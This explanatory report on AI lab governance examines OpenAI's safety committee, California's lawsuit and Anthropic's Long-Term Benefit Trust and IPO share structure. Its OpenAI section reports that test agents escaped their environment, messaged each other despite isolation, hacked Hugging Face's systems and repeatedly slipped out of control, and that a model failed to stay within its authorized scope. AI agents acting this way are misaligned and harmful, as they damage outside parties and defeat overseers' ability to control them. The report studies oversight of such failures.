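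Christiano changes little on the full board, where nine of 11 directors still also serve the company. He could matter more on the SSC. If its four members from 2024 are all still there, he and Kolter hold two of the five seats and need one more vote for a majority. He also has the safety experience that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI researcher, found lacking in the directors who joined after Altman's return.

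### What the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents running on unreleased OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack is a useful test of the SSC because OpenAI staff had noticed signs of trouble for weeks and could have reported them to the committee.

Not For Private Gain's timeline starts on May 12, when agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began exchanging messages. A team noticed this in May but did not understand its significance. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required." On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later.

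The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, recounts OpenAI's claim that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company days later. If that is true, the SSC could not have stopped the attack while it was happening. The committee could have acted on the earlier warnings, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about them or what part it played in the decisions to continue.

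If nobody told the committee, managers still controlled what directors knew, as OpenAI's directors had complained in 2023. The committee's right to information would not have helped much, because directors could not have asked about a message board they didn't know existed. If the committee did know and let the tests continue, it either misjudged the danger or lacked the expertise to see it. More staff might have helped in either case, but a duty to report such incidents would help only if the committee had not been told.

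The committee's usual review may also have come too late. Kolter described reviewing models before release, but these models did their damage during testing. The committee's mandate covers model development, so it could also have asked to approve dangerous tests.

Not For Private Gain asks whether OpenAI broke the rule that its directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues. The incident is weak evidence that it did. The rule binds directors, and the people who decided to resume testing on July 7 were apparently employees. Employees can also run a careless test without thinking about stockholders' returns. If the directors never heard about the warnings, even the strictest duty on them could not have affected the outcome.

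When OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on July 21, it said that the SSC would oversee the investigation. The committee was therefore supervising an inquiry into a failure for which it may have been partly responsible. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation of the agents' behavior in August, but it did not cover what the directors knew.

OpenAI's public defense has focused on its safeguards. The company called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls on agents and more isolated test environments. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Not For Private Gain partly agrees, noting that models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organizations' systems. It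 considers OpenAI's case the most serious because the agents coordinated with one another and OpenAI found the problem early but failed to fix it.

OpenAI said in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, that it would let four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Two days later it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from training through release. The outside assessors could answer the criticism about staff better than a few new hires would, provided they report their findings to the SSC as well as to managers.

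### The pauses and the shelved release

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training and evaluation of its next model, Astra, after a preliminary finding that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. A significant number of these workloads were still on hold on August 18, pending stricter security. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28. In September it again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work. Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model failed to reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

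*Not For Private Gain* describes the August pause as the company following its own safety framework, and Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) repeats OpenAI's description of the September pause as the company's decision. Neither describes a role for the SSC. Under OpenAI's framework, Altman or his designee would ordinarily decide whether to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, and the committee would need to overrule him only if he wanted to release it.

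If management made all three decisions, they show that OpenAI's managers will sometimes accept a delay. That is good news, but it does not test the SSC, which exists for cases where a delay would be bad for the company but good for everyone else. After a public disaster, the managers also had commercial reasons for caution. Another attack could have brought lawsuits or new laws, and OpenAI was preparing to sell its shares to the public.

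In a November 30 essay, OpenAI said that the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow similar standards. It called for shared standards so that cautious companies would not fall behind. OpenAI had an interest in describing its sacrifice as large, but the pause does seem to have hurt its position, which fits the theory that companies lose ground to competitors when they delay.

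### What customers and investors did

OpenAI's sales grew in the third quarter of 2026. Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*, a Russian summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, puts revenue for the quarter at about $10 billion. The margins and losses it gives imply an increase of roughly 50% from the previous quarter. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says* that business customers had overtaken consumers as the largest source of revenue. He credited a new model and better coding tools. JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy AI services that included OpenAI's cybersecurity models.

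These customers had little reason to leave over the attack, because it damaged somebody else's computers. The products they were using still worked, and the pauses affected models that OpenAI was still training or testing. The September pause also came too late to affect that quarter's revenue much. If it delayed a product that customers wanted, the lost revenue would appear in later quarters.

In September OpenAI sought to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI lowered its targets to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investor interest fell short. It had raised $11 billion of the smaller target by November.

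That valuation was 11% below what OpenAI had asked for, but 47% above its March valuation of $852 billion. Mint attributes the difficulty to market jitters over AI. Worries about lawsuits and delayed models could be part of that, but so could OpenAI's operating loss of $10.9 billion in a single quarter. A company losing money that fast depends on its investors, so they could have demanded either a better-staffed safety committee or fewer delays. The lower valuation doesn't show which they would have preferred.

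### California's lawsuit and the mission report

By July 2026 the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI. In October it subpoenaed the company about the Hugging Face incident, and on November 16 Bonta sued the company and the Foundation in San Francisco.

The complaint blames the attack on an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also quotes part of the warning about loss of control from Christiano, a director of the Foundation, which is a defendant in the suit, and attributes the quote to current and former OpenAI employees.

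Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. As in the states' case against Meta, these laws apply whether or not a charity controls the company. The unfair competition law also lets him challenge OpenAI's public statements about safety as misleading, without proving what the directors were thinking when they made a decision.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is less than three minutes of OpenAI's revenue. A court could count violations differently and reach a far larger total. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change its practices under a court order, which could affect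 the company much more. No court had ruled on the allegations when the suit was reported.

The complaint also suggests that the memorandum did not give the state enough information. OpenAI's senior managers had to be available to Bonta's office every quarter, yet the office still needed subpoenas. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) describes this as an accusation of stonewalling. Pusateri said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to do so.

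Bonta sued despite the state's financial interest in the industry. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it connected to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating, and in October it demanded documents from both companies about their safety incidents and safeguards.

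OpenAI's first annual report on its mission, which should have given the public more information, was due around the end of October 2026, a year after the conversion. The company does not appear to have published it by early December. OpenAI might argue that it has until the end of the calendar year, because the requirement is to report "at least annually".

Not For Private Gain calls for the report to explain when the SSC used its powers, what staff it has, how it learned of the incidents before the Hugging Face attack, and whether it reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The answers would be much more useful than a general account of the mission, and most would reveal nothing about how to build or attack a model.

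Another watchdog, the Midas Project, complained in September that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised for Astra, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, says it is hard to know how well such companies are governed because the law requires them to publish so little.

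### What a stock market listing could change

OpenAI filed its first paperwork for a listing in June 2026. Later that month, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company might wait until 2027 because Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. By December 1, EconoTimes gave the expected date as the first half of 2027.

In July, EyesOnOpenAI had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to pause the listing, or attach conditions to it, until OpenAI fully disclosed its governance risks. Two members of the coalition, Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy, made the case in a Fortune article, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026). They point out that the SEC was proposing to require less disclosure from companies with higher valuations, at a time when OpenAI might be worth $1 trillion.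 They wanted investors to know that a charity with a duty to put its mission above the share price would control the board.

The SEC's job is to protect investors, so it is unlikely to tell OpenAI to strengthen the SSC. But disclosure could help the committee indirectly. Listed companies have to file their material contracts, which may include the one that gives the SSC its approval right. Investors who had read that contract before buying shares would find it harder to complain when the committee used the right. Disclosure could also lead investors to pay less for the shares, which would give the directors a reason to weaken the committee before the listing.

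A stock market listing would make it easier for stockholders to sue over the directors' balancing duty. The minimum stake needed to sue would fall from 2% of the shares, worth $25 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, to shares worth $2 million. Stockholders could argue that the directors neglected the public, or that they sacrificed profit on a matter that was not really about safety. The second claim is easier to make while OpenAI leaves "safety and security issues" undefined.

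The Foundation's Class N stock would still protect OpenAI from a takeover, because a bidder who bought all the other shares could remove some directors but not choose their replacements. Not For Private Gain also wants OpenAI to confirm that the SSC's contractual rights will remain in force after the listing.

The Foundation's ordinary shares give it less protection each time OpenAI sells new stock. Not For Private Gain calculates that its stake would have fallen from 26% to 22.3% if the whole $122 billion investment of March 2026 bought new shares. With one vote per share, investors would then need about 86% of the remaining votes to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes, down from 90%. Selling more new shares in a public listing would lower that percentage further.

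Aguilar and Bracy warn investors that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board. Selling them would make the SSC more independent, because delaying a model would no longer cost the Foundation money. But the Foundation would then have no ordinary shares to vote against removing a director who supported a delay.

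## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before the stock market listing

Most of the people who can replace OpenAI's directors are those same directors. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, gave a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), the right to elect a majority of its board. The trustees own no part of the company. Stockholders can probably revoke the trust's right, but in October 2026, while Anthropic was seeking investors for its listing, the agreement that would show how was still not public.

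### What the trustees can do

The documents for Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. Lawyers redesigned the committee in the meantime. When Anthropic closed its third round in May 2023, it amended its certificate of incorporation to create Class T stock, which only the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds. This stock carries the right to elect directors but has almost no financial value. According to Anthropic, investors in that round and later ones received their own board seat at the same time.

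Morley and colleagues explain that the trust's purpose matches the company's. Trustees must use their powers to see that Anthropic strikes the balance the law requires of a PBC's directors, so, like the directors, they have no duty to put safety first. They differ from most directors mainly in having no money at stake.

The trust has five voting trustees, who serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and since then the trustees have chosen their own successors. Before choosing a successor, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. A sixth, administrative trustee has no say in these decisions and exists to keep the trust under Delaware law.

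Trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose. The company may refuse some requests, such as those that would expose customers' confidential information or whose burden would clearly far outweigh their benefit. The trustees' right is stronger than the one the statute gives stockholders of a public benefit corporation, though Anthropic's managers initially decide what to withhold.

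The trust's power to choose directors grew in steps, from one of the board's five seats to two and then three. Anthropic said it did this because it wanted time to correct an experimental design, and because it thought a young company works best with few people to consult, while a mature one affects outsiders more and needs more checks. Under the certificate, the last step would come on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever was earlier.

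The trust gained the power to choose most of Anthropic's directors in November 2024, about two and a half years before the deadline. Money from Amazon and Google probably brought the date forward. According to CNA's *Anthropic's path from AI startup to industry-defining IPO*, the company's first three rounds raised only $1.15 billion, but in the autumn of 2023 Amazon and Google agreed to invest up to $6 billion between them.

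The trustees have no direct power to stop a model. They receive advance notice of certain major actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. They also get five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half of the votes. If they object, they must act through the directors they elect. Those directors would have some freedom to turn down a buyer. According to CNA's *Explainer-What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, a Delaware judge ruled in 2026 that a PBC need not get the highest reasonable price when it is up for sale.

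The trust also cannot easily sue directors who neglect the mission, because it owns a single share, far short of the 2% stake a stockholder needs to enforce a PBC's balancing duty. Of the four powers that make up safety oversight, it has a good claim to information and a strong power to replace directors, and it has to use those two to achieve anything else.

### Why large stockholder majorities can change the trust

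Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to offer it as an example to others. It wanted the arrangement to be hard to undo when the stakes were high, but thought few people get something like this right on the first try, so it allowed amendments in three ways. The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change. Until the trustees gained the right to elect a majority of the board, they could also agree on one with the directors. A large enough majority of stockholders can also make a change without the trustees.

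The second route had to close eventually, because trustees who choose most of the directors could otherwise have expanded their own powers with the help of a friendly board. The third, which Anthropic calls a "failsafe", protects stockholders from trustees who turn out to be incompetent or hostile to the business. The required majority rises as Anthropic gains experience with the trust and its models become more powerful.

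The same majority could act against trustees because directors they elected had delayed a profitable but dangerous model. The trust's protection against this depends on the size of the majority and who holds the votes.

### The thresholds in the 2024 certificate

Anthropic did not publish the figures in 2023. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes them from a copy of the certificate that its author obtained from the state of Delaware in 2024. Stockholders had two ways to approve an amendment to the trust's rights. Both became harder to use in November 2025, a year after the trust gained the right to a board majority.

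| Route | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single vote | 75% of all votes | 85% of all votes |
| Group by group: founders' voting common stock | More than half | 75% |
| Group by group: Series A preferred stock, from the 2021 round | More than half | 50% |
| Group by group: votes of all other voting preferred stock | More than half | 75% |

The group-by-group route needs all three groups to agree. Neither route counts non-voting preferred stock or the trust's own Class T stock. Employees' common stock counts only in the single vote, so the founders and outside investors could together approve a change without employees' votes.

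The published 85% threshold makes the trust look safer than it was, because the group-by-group route can take far fewer votes. Suppose founders hold 20% of the votes, employees 15%, Series A investors 5% and later investors 60%. (These numbers are invented, since Anthropic had not published its stockholder list.) Until November 2025, this route required just over half the votes in each group except employees, so slightly more than 42.5% of all votes (10% + 2.5% + 30%) could have changed the trust. Since then, the minimum has been 62.5% (15% + 2.5% + 45%). Whatever the real holdings are, this route can never require more than 75% of the votes.

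An opponent of the change has to block both routes to protect the trust. In this example, a fund that bought only the later preferred stock could do so today with slightly more than 15% of all votes, because that is also a quarter of the later investors' votes. Before November 2025 it would have needed 30%. The founders, who hold 20%, now have a veto on both routes. At first the other stockholders could have reached the required 75% without them, but they cannot reach the current 85%. The Series A investors, whose round was led by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, can block the group-by-group route with just over half of a small class, but they cannot block the single vote.

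In this example, no single investor could abolish the trust, and a large investor that valued it could block its abolition. The thresholds give the trust some protection by requiring broad agreement among stockholders, but in a dispute over an expensive safety delay, nearly all stockholders would have the same financial reason to agree to abolish it.

More helpfully for the trust, the certificate also requires at least 75% of the board to approve any amendment to the Class T provisions or to the amendment rules themselves. That means four of five directors or six of seven, so any two can block a change. The trust therefore gained a veto over these amendments once it had two loyal directors, well before it had a majority.

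This requirement doesn't fit Anthropic's description of a failsafe that works without the trustees. If stockholders need the votes of directors whom the trustees chose and can dismiss, the trustees can usually block the change. AI Lab Watch wrote that the description would be "odd and misleading" if it referred to the certificate, and suggested that it might refer to the trust agreement. Delaware law supports that guess, because stockholders can never amend a certificate without the board, so a power they can use alone has to be in another document.

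### What the later certificates changed

Anthropic amended its certificate again in September 2026, as it prepared for its listing. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026) found no provision in the amended certificate that lets other stockholders override the trust. The certificate allows Class T stock to be converted into ordinary common stock, but only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. Like AI Lab Watch, loops concludes that any override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

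It is unclear whether the September amendment removed anything. In 2024 AI Lab Watch had already noticed two clauses that together seemed to mean that Class T stock would exist until the trust chose to convert it, and that Anthropic could not disempower the trust before then. AI Lab Watch said this reading "seems crazy" because it contradicted the thresholds elsewhere in the certificate, and assumed it had misunderstood. The two writers may be describing much the same text. AI Lab Watch also warned that its author lacked the background to spot a well-hidden loophole.

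If the override is in the trust agreement, its use is also harder for the public to see. Any change to the certificate would be on file in Delaware, as it was when Anthropic created Class T. But stockholders could perhaps amend the trust agreement to replace the trustees or alter their duties without changing the certificate or the trust's share. The trust did not have to make any public filings about the agreement.

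Earlier amendments show how much can change without public attention. By 2025 Anthropic had added a clause on decisions listed in another unpublished document, the Investors' Rights Agreement. The clause allowed that agreement to require, for each of these decisions, the consent of either the director elected by preferred stockholders or at least 61% of the serving directors. The trust could elect three of five directors, but they would make up only 60% of the board, so they would have needed a fourth vote or the consent of the investors' director.

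Outsiders cannot tell whether dismissing the chief executive was among the listed decisions. If it was, the clause took away much of what the trust had gained in November 2024. The September 2026 certificate no longer has the 61% rule, according to loops, although the investors' director keeps some influence over new stock issues and probably has other powers under the unpublished agreement. Oversight may have weakened and then recovered within about two years. Outsiders know about these changes only because a few of them ordered copies of the certificate from Delaware and compared them.

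Anthropic also changed its stated public benefit, a change that was easier to understand but less important. The first certificate, which Willison quotes, committed the company in 2021 to develop advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity." Later versions replaced this with "the long term benefit of humanity", which the May 2026 certificate still used. The new wording better fits a concern with catastrophic risk, since a company could improve culture and technology for years while making a disaster more likely. It also matters to the trustees, whose purpose follows the company's. But it gave nobody a new power and left the directors' duty as easy to satisfy as before.

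### Appointments and empty seats

The trust has often been slow to use its power to elect directors. Its first director was due in September 2023, but Anthropic announced the election of Jay Kreps, a software executive, only in May 2024. AI Lab Watch asked about the delay and how the trustees had picked him, but found no answer in the certificate. The trust became entitled to a second seat that July and a third in November. Its next announced choice was Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in May 2025.

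By then the trust could have had a majority for six months. It had only two directors, enough to block an amendment to its own rights but not enough to outvote the others. The trustees may have preferred to wait for good candidates. If so, while they waited, nobody they had chosen held the seat that would have given them a majority on ordinary board decisions.

Chris Liddell, who worked in Donald Trump's first White House, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined later. Anthropic's announcement did not say who had appointed Liddell, and loops infers that it was the trust because the other seats are accounted for. The board had meanwhile grown to seven seats. In early October 2026 they were divided as follows:

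| Who elects the directors | Seats | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| Common stockholders | 2 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| Voting preferred stockholders | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |

Kreps had resigned in May, presumably over a conflict of interest, and five months later the trust had not replaced him. The trust had a majority of the board's seats, but the vacancy left three directors it had elected and three it had not. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, had an extra vote to break a tie, so management would have won if the board had split along those lines. He could not use that vote where he had a conflict of interest, such as on a proposal to dismiss him, but a tie would have left him in his job anyway.

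The trust was also slow to replace its members. Jason Matheny, who runs the research organization RAND, left in December 2023, and Paul Christiano left the following April. For a time, the only trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, who had all run charities. Christiano, the only career AI safety researcher among the original five, is now on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit.

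Later appointments brought in other kinds of experience. According to Anthropic, the trustees chose Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, in consultation with the company. In January 2026 they added Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Anthropic, 2026). Both are well qualified to judge how a government or a court might see a problem, but they would presumably have to rely on others to judge the quality of a safety test.

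### The argument that the trust is powerless

AI Lab Watch bought the certificate to answer questions raised in an earlier essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. The essay argued that a right to elect directors means little if stockholders can cancel it, and that nobody could assess this without knowing the required majorities and who owned the voting stock. The certificate gave the required majorities. After reading it, AI Lab Watch called finding nothing bad "a small positive update", but thought most of the stockholders' power over the trust probably came from the agreement it could not see.

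The essay also raised the right of Anthropic and certain long-standing stockholders to enforce the trust, which AI Lab Watch feared was a simple way to subvert it. Part of this worry has a good answer, because somebody has to be able to enforce a trust that has no beneficiaries, and on the usual understanding Anthropic and these stockholders could sue only if the trustees broke the rules. But the rules include balancing the stockholders' financial interests, so investors could at least try to argue that trustees who cared only about safety had failed in their duty. Members of the public have no matching right to enforce the trust if they think the trustees have neglected safety.

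Another objection is that the trust cannot dismiss anybody who runs the company. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed this to TheWrap for *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* in December 2023, soon after OpenAI's board fired and reinstated Sam Altman. The spokesperson said that even with three of five directors, the trust "would not be able to terminate employees." NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reached the same conclusion from the 2026 prospectus.

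The trustees cannot fire Anthropic's chief executive themselves, but this is less of a weakness than it sounds, because ordinary stockholders can't either. They elect directors who can. If Anthropic's directors refused, the trustees could replace the ones they had elected and ask the new ones. This takes longer, but it requires two groups of people to agree, which might have helped at OpenAI, where four directors acted in a hurry. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that the company wanted stability, but she still thought something like the Altman affair could happen there.

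If it did, the trustees would face the same problem as OpenAI's old board. Anthropic's staff own stock and could leave for a competitor, and no clause on Class T shares prevents that. The trustees might be in an even weaker position, since they are part-time outsiders whom most employees have probably never met. But they have a clear advantage over OpenAI's Foundation because they are not on the company's board, so they have no seats to lose in a settlement and would not have to judge their own decisions as directors.

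Critics also doubt that the trustees want to use their power for safety. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Anthropic's governance weak, opaque and influenced by investors. It says that at least one director chosen by the trust has shown no interest in the risk of extinction, and suggests that fundraising and competition drive decisions more than formal safety rules do. Mowshowitz (2026) studied the prospectus and, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, described the trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body."

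The appointments support that description. In Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025), Shah attributes the choice of Hastings to his leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to dealing with AI's social challenges. Hastings had recently given $50 million to Bowdoin College for research on AI and humanity, and had served on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft. A board needs people like this. Experienced directors may be better than researchers at getting answers out of managers, but they may also be slower to notice when a technical answer is wrong.

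No public record shows the trustees removing a director, or the directors they chose outvoting management. The trust also advises Anthropic on its safety policy, but if trustees had privately persuaded managers to be more careful, there would be no public evidence of it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the trust has ever changed a decision about a model. Anthropic never promised that the trust would intervene often, and expected it to deal mainly with extreme events.

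Critics who call the trust powerless object to the same provision that Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch" and expect to restrain the trustees. Both arguments depend on the provision's terms, which were still secret in October 2026. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in German, says that the trust can block important decisions and that its rules remain undisclosed. According to loops's reading of the certificate, the trust gets notice of major actions, but only its directors could block them.

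Another unpublished contract could limit even the trust's choice of directors. The certificate implies that the trust has joined a "Voting Agreement", which loops thinks might bind it to appoint directors in certain ways. Such agreements are common among investors in private companies and often only record who fills which seat. But if this one gave managers a say in the trust's nominees, the trust would be much less independent than its right to four seats suggests.

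### Amazon and Google without votes

Amazon and Google paid for much of Anthropic's growth without acquiring votes. Google joined Anthropic's May 2023 funding round and agreed in October to invest up to $2 billion. Amazon committed up to $4 billion in September 2023 and another $4 billion in November 2024. Because their stock had no general voting rights, they could not help elect the investors' director or vote to override the trust.

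Anthropic thereby kept two of its largest investors, the two with the most obvious interests of their own, out of the amendment process. Both sell computing power to Anthropic, and Google also competes with it. A large voting stake would have let either company bargain over the trust whenever Anthropic needed more computing power.

The same terms make an override slightly easier for everyone else. If partners without votes own 25% of the company, the other 75% of the shares carry all the votes, so an 85% supermajority of the votes represents only 63.75% of the company. Amazon and Google also could not vote to block an override if they wanted to keep the trust. That might matter little, since neither has an evident financial reason to save it.

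Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) keeps this arrangement in the listing, which also gives the founders a share with 50.1% of the general votes. Strategic partners are the main holders of Anthropic's Class N stock, which carries voting rights only where the law requires them. If a partner sells this stock to an unaffiliated buyer, it generally converts into Class A stock, which has one vote per share. Amazon, for example, could not use its stake to elect a director, but unaffiliated investors who bought the stake generally could vote.

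Microsoft's part in Altman's return shows that a company can have influence without votes. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion, so its suppliers can hurt it badly by delivering late or refusing to expand. Anthropic has some protection that OpenAI lacked in 2023. Its suppliers are rivals, each of which would welcome business the other lost, and it had $131 billion on hand, which makes it less dependent on the next investment. A supplier would also lose a lot by driving away a customer that has promised to spend so much. But if the trustees tried to hold back an important model, Amazon and Google could pressure managers and staff without changing the certificate or casting a vote.

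## Anthropic's charter at its stock market listing

Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market listing on October 26, 2026, and amended it on November 2. Unlike Amazon and Google, people who bought shares in the offering got votes, but too few to decide anything. The new certificate of incorporation gives seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. It also lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elect a majority of the directors, with a condition on one seat that many accounts of the prospectus leave out.

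### Five classes of stock

Anthropic has five classes of common stock and sold only one of them to the public (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Two of the classes consist of a single share each.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits | How it ends or converts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other ordinary stockholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote while Class F exists | Yes | Does not convert |
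| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No | Ends when Class F ends |
| F | The founders' company, one share | 50.1% of the general vote | No | Ends after 90 days with fewer than three founders in the company |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes | Generally becomes Class A if sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
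| T | The LTBT, one share | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No | No expiry date |

According to Mowshowitz, employees' Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity. An employee who intends to keep all of their stock therefore has little or no say on the matters Class E covers.

Anthropic also put 846.8 million of its Class N shares into its own Public Benefit Fund. These shares have no general vote, so whoever manages the fund can't use them to support the founders or the trust. Lichtenberg puts them at about 5% of the company, which implies roughly 17 billion shares in total.

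### The founders' 50.1%

The founders hold the Class F share through Founder LLC, whose members are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that Benjamin Mann, whom the prospectus describes as "often referred to as a co-founder", is not a member.

If every Class A holder votes for a proposal and Founder LLC votes against it, the proposal fails by 50.1% to 49.9%. The margin would be wider in practice because the founders also own Class A stock. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, those shares give each founder another 1.6% of the total vote after the offering. Together, the seven founders therefore hold about 61% of the vote.

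Unlike new voting shares at Alphabet, new Class A stock does not dilute this control. It only divides the 49.9% among more people.

Each founder has pledged to donate 80% of their Anthropic equity. Under ordinary supervoting stock, a founder who donated that much would usually lose most of their votes, but Lichtenberg reports that an Anthropic founder can give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over Class F. A founder who started with about 240 million shares would then have about 4.8 million left. Three founders with that many shares each would own less than 0.1% of the company and could still keep Class F, which has 50.1% of the vote, in existence.

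Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority decides. With seven members, any four can direct the whole 50.1%, even if the other three and every public stockholder object. If only three members are left, any two can direct it.

When the founders cannot produce a majority, Class F votes in the same proportions as the Class A stock. If six founders remain and split three to three on a proposal that 60% of Class A votes support, Class F also casts 60% of its votes in favor, and the proposal passes with 60% of the total. Public stockholders therefore decide when the founders are deadlocked. A deadlock requires a departure or an abstention, because seven founders voting yes or no cannot split evenly.

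This arrangement gives Dario Amodei less power than Musk has at SpaceX or Zuckerberg has at Meta. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, also draws the contrast with Musk. Four of Amodei's colleagues could use Class F to elect someone else to his board seat. This is a real check on one person, but it depends on people who have worked together for years, two of whom are siblings.

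Class F disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Class A holders then have the whole general vote, but the board also becomes staggered. The directors will divide into three groups of similar size, serving three-year terms, according to a Reuters report carried by the Utah news site KSL. As long as the trust still elects a majority of the board, an investor can't take control even by winning every seat open to stockholders, so the staggered terms would matter more if the trust had lost that majority by then.

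### How the earlier investors agreed to it

In September 2026, Anthropic asked its existing stockholders to approve voting control for its founders. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), relaying news from The Information, describes the structure as modeled on that of Palantir, a software company whose founders also have special voting stock. Gordon and Bebchuk worried about this kind of midstream amendment, which changes the rules after investors have paid for their shares. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, when the founders did not have this power.

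A stock market listing is an example of the inducements Gordon warned about, because early investors want to be able to sell. Enough of them must have agreed to Class F, since the listing went ahead with it. Some may have thought founder control would be good for the company, and others may have cared more about the listing than about votes they rarely used, but we can't tell which from their approval alone.

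### Who controls the board

Most reports say that the trust elects four of the seven directors. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, writes that it can appoint and remove all four. The Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News gives a more complicated rule:

- The trust elects and removes three directors by itself.
- Other stockholders elect three directors, which in practice means that the founders do.
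- The trust nominates the seventh director, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee.

The two accounts are compatible. Four seats belong to the trust's class of stock, but the trust can fill only three of them on its own. The Associated Press expects the founders to control the nominating committee, so the trust and the founders would both have to accept the seventh director.

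Founders can sit on that committee because the trust has the power to elect a majority of the board. Under the exchange's rules, that power makes Anthropic a controlled company, which need not have an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its founders, on the committee. As a member, she would help decide whom the trust may appoint.

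If the board voted on whether to delay a profitable model, and the trust's three directors wanted the delay while the founders' three opposed it, the seventh director would decide. If that director sided with the founders, the trustees could not remove that director unless the committee agreed. Gadinis makes this point in the Associated Press report, saying that the trustees might not be able to remove a majority of the board.

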